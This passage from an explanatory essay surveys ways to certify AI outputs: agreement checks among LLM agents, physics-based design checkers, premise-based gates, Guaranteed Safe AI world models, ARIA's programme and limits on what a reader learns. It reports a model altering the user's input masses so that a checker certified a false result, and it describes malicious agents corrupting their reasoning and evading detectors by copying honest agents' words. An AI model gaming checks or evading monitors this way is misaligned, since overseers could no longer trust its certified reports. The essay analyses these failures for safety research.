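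The proof now relies on how the generative model depicts rain. If the model draws rain as grey streaks and never as drops on the camera lens, the certificate doesn't cover drops. A line also contains only one version of rain for each picture, while real rain varies. People can at least look at images along the line and judge whether they are realistic, which they can't do with a region of text embeddings.

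Yuan and colleagues say the approach extends easily to other inputs such as text. Continuity looks harder to achieve for text, because "two tablets" cannot change gradually into "twenty tablets". Boxes built from paraphrases have the same difficulty, since most points between two sentences don't correspond to any sentence.

### Restricting answers until a program can check them

For text, a company can instead limit what a model may say. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback. In its system, ten AI agents each give a verdict on claims about the climate and explain their reasoning, and up to two of the agents may be malicious. The system certifies agreement in meaning if at least five answers with the same verdict have embeddings within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central answer.

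The honest agents' explanations varied too much for this test. Including 90% of them would have required a limit of 0.992 radians. Attackers who kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning typically produced answers 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the honest centre, so the wider limit would have included those answers too. Even with the limit of 0.65, all the agreements certified in a ten-task pilot included corrupted reasoning.

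At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a simple measure of shared vocabulary caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, depending on their type, while comparing embeddings caught 0% to 8%. Developers train embedding models to ignore differences in wording, and the one tested also ignored small edits that widened a claim or changed its time span. Xu and colleagues warn that an attacker could defeat the vocabulary measure by copying the honest agents' words.

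Changing the format made a larger difference. In a separate test on eight tasks, agents either explained a verdict freely or answered a factual question in at most six words. The median distance of honest answers from their centre was 0.430 radians for the explanations and 0.020 for the short answers. The 90th percentile fell only from 0.679 to 0.435, so some honest short answers still differed considerably, but most were nearly identical strings that a program could compare without an embedding. The short format makes agreement easy to certify largely because it removes the reasoning, whose meaning was hard to compare. Agreement also doesn't rule out a mistake that all the agents share.

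Engineering designs can go beyond six words and still have an exact test. In Vyas and Stoev's *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes a design and an ordinary program checks it against physical equations. For an electrical filter with resistance R and capacitance C, the cutoff frequency is 1/(2πRC). If the model proposes 1,600 ohms and 0.1 microfarads, the program calculates about 995 hertz and compares that with the requested cutoff. The system returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown".

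The program must also check the design that the user asked about. In one test, the user gave two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 times the Sun's and asked the system to verify that a quantity called the chirp mass was 50. The true value is 28.1. When the language model was allowed to supply the masses to the checker, it sometimes changed them to a pair that gave 50, and the checker certified the altered pair. This happened in 10 of 15 trials on three such goals. Vyas and Stoev prevented this by taking the masses from the user's goal and having the program calculate the result.

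With this rule, the system issued no false certificates in 80 adversarial trials. The trials alone would support only an upper limit of about 3.7% on the failure rate, but the paper's main argument is that the model cannot write the certified value. The system certified designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals, while the same language model working alone produced valid designs for 26. The "impossible" verdict is weaker than the "certified" one because it rests on repeated failed attempts, and the system wrongly gave it to one achievable goal.

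These certificates hold only under the assumptions built into the equations. A drug particle that is stable in theory may clump in the laboratory because of forces the equations leave out. The guarantee also depends on reading the fixed values correctly from the user's request. A semantic decoding constraint, such as equivalence to an existing program, has a similar limit, because the new program keeps any mistakes in the original.

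When no equation can settle the question, a certificate can name the judgement it needs. Koomullil lists five kinds of premise that a person or machine-learning model must supply:

- whether two texts are paraphrases
- whether a document supports or contradicts a claim
- how to split an answer into separate claims
- how much confidence each step of an argument deserves
- whether samples are independent and come from the same distribution.

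Suppose a medical tool splits a recommendation into claims and finds strong support for most of them, but the label contradicts the claim that the drug suits a patient with weak kidneys. The average support score might still be 95%. Koomullil's gate adds up the weight of contradicted claims separately and provably blocks the answer if the total exceeds a limit. In a test on general-knowledge questions, the gate caught every inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. The proof assumes that another model has correctly recognised each contradiction. The gate also offers no protection if the documents are false and the answer agrees with them.

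Some premises can be tested before anyone relies on them. One of Koomullil's certificates applies only if edits that change a text's meaning move its embedding further than edits that preserve the meaning. This was true for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries. A company that handles short questions could therefore reject the certificate even though its proof is correct.

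### Harm in a model of the world

Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after somebody reads it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including those consequences in the proof. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

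A very simple world model for the health chatbot might assume that any daily dose of some drug up to 4,000 milligrams is harmless, and that patients take at most twice what the chatbot advises. A verifier could then prove that no patient is harmed if the chatbot never recommends more than 2,000 milligrams a day. This guarantee is about patients, but it fails for someone who takes three times the advised dose or whose liver can't tolerate the drug.

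Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each patient and requiring safety for all of them, as the factor of two does here. The model then doesn't have to predict exactly what each patient will do. A larger set makes the proof more believable but rules out more of the useful advice.

They use a ban on harmful advice as an example of a specification that is hard to write. It would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm. Forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law). They also suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications give different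 results.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather examine specific threats directly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, calls this talk one of the two most substantive critiques.

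Dalrymple and colleagues had already considered the objection that the world is too complex to model. Part of their answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001% gives 99%, but an ε of 0.1% gives only 37%. The calculation is simple, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and ordinary testing may provide little evidence for it in new situations.

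Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This reasonably answers the claim that no such model can exist, but it doesn't show that people could understand one well enough to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

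Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This matters when experts can inspect the assumptions, as engineers can with a limit on a motor's speed. But the assumptions in a trained simulator with billions of weights are about as hard to inspect as those in the AI it is meant to check.

Research on learned world models supports the concern about accuracy. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that good predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. Researchers would measure the error between the two models, which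 could help justify a value such as ε.

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme in 2024 to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for releasing powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped a plan to fund a team to train specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the needed skills.

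In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann explains that £18 million has moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. This is a sensible place to start because engineers can define the network traffic a firewall should block far more exactly than they can define harmful advice. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so part of the programme develops ways for people to audit them.

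### Limits on what a reader learns

A company can also define harm by how a model's replies change a reader's beliefs. The guarantee from Glukhov, Han and colleagues limits how much the replies are expected to increase a reader's confidence in forbidden answers. The limit applies only to those answers, so a reply that leaves someone certain of a permitted answer, even a wrong one, does not count as a leak.

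They compare the approach to a change in privacy research. Organisations once tried to protect people by removing names from data, but others could still identify individuals by combining details such as age and address. Differential privacy replaced a list of forbidden fields with a limit on what published results reveal about any one person. A limit on leaks would similarly replace a list of forbidden replies.

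Because the limit applies to an average, it permits some replies that reveal everything. Suppose a reader thinks the correct answer to a forbidden question has a probability of 0.25, and one reply would make them certain of it. With a permitted average of 0.1, the company can send that reply about 7% of the time, so a reader who could ask 12 times would have a 59% chance of seeing it.

The company also has to decide which readers to protect against. To protect against a reader who starts with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.25, the company could send the same reply only 1.4% of the time. Adding less informed readers to the guarantee therefore makes the model less useful to everyone.

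Nobody can measure a person's probabilities directly. Glukhov, Han and colleagues instead used small language models as the readers, and measured the probability each assigned to the correct answer to a multiple-choice question before and after it received another model's replies. This makes the leak measurable, but a person may know more than the small model or draw different conclusions from the same text. Questions about dangerous knowledge are also rarely multiple-choice, and for open questions somebody would first have to decide which answers are forbidden.
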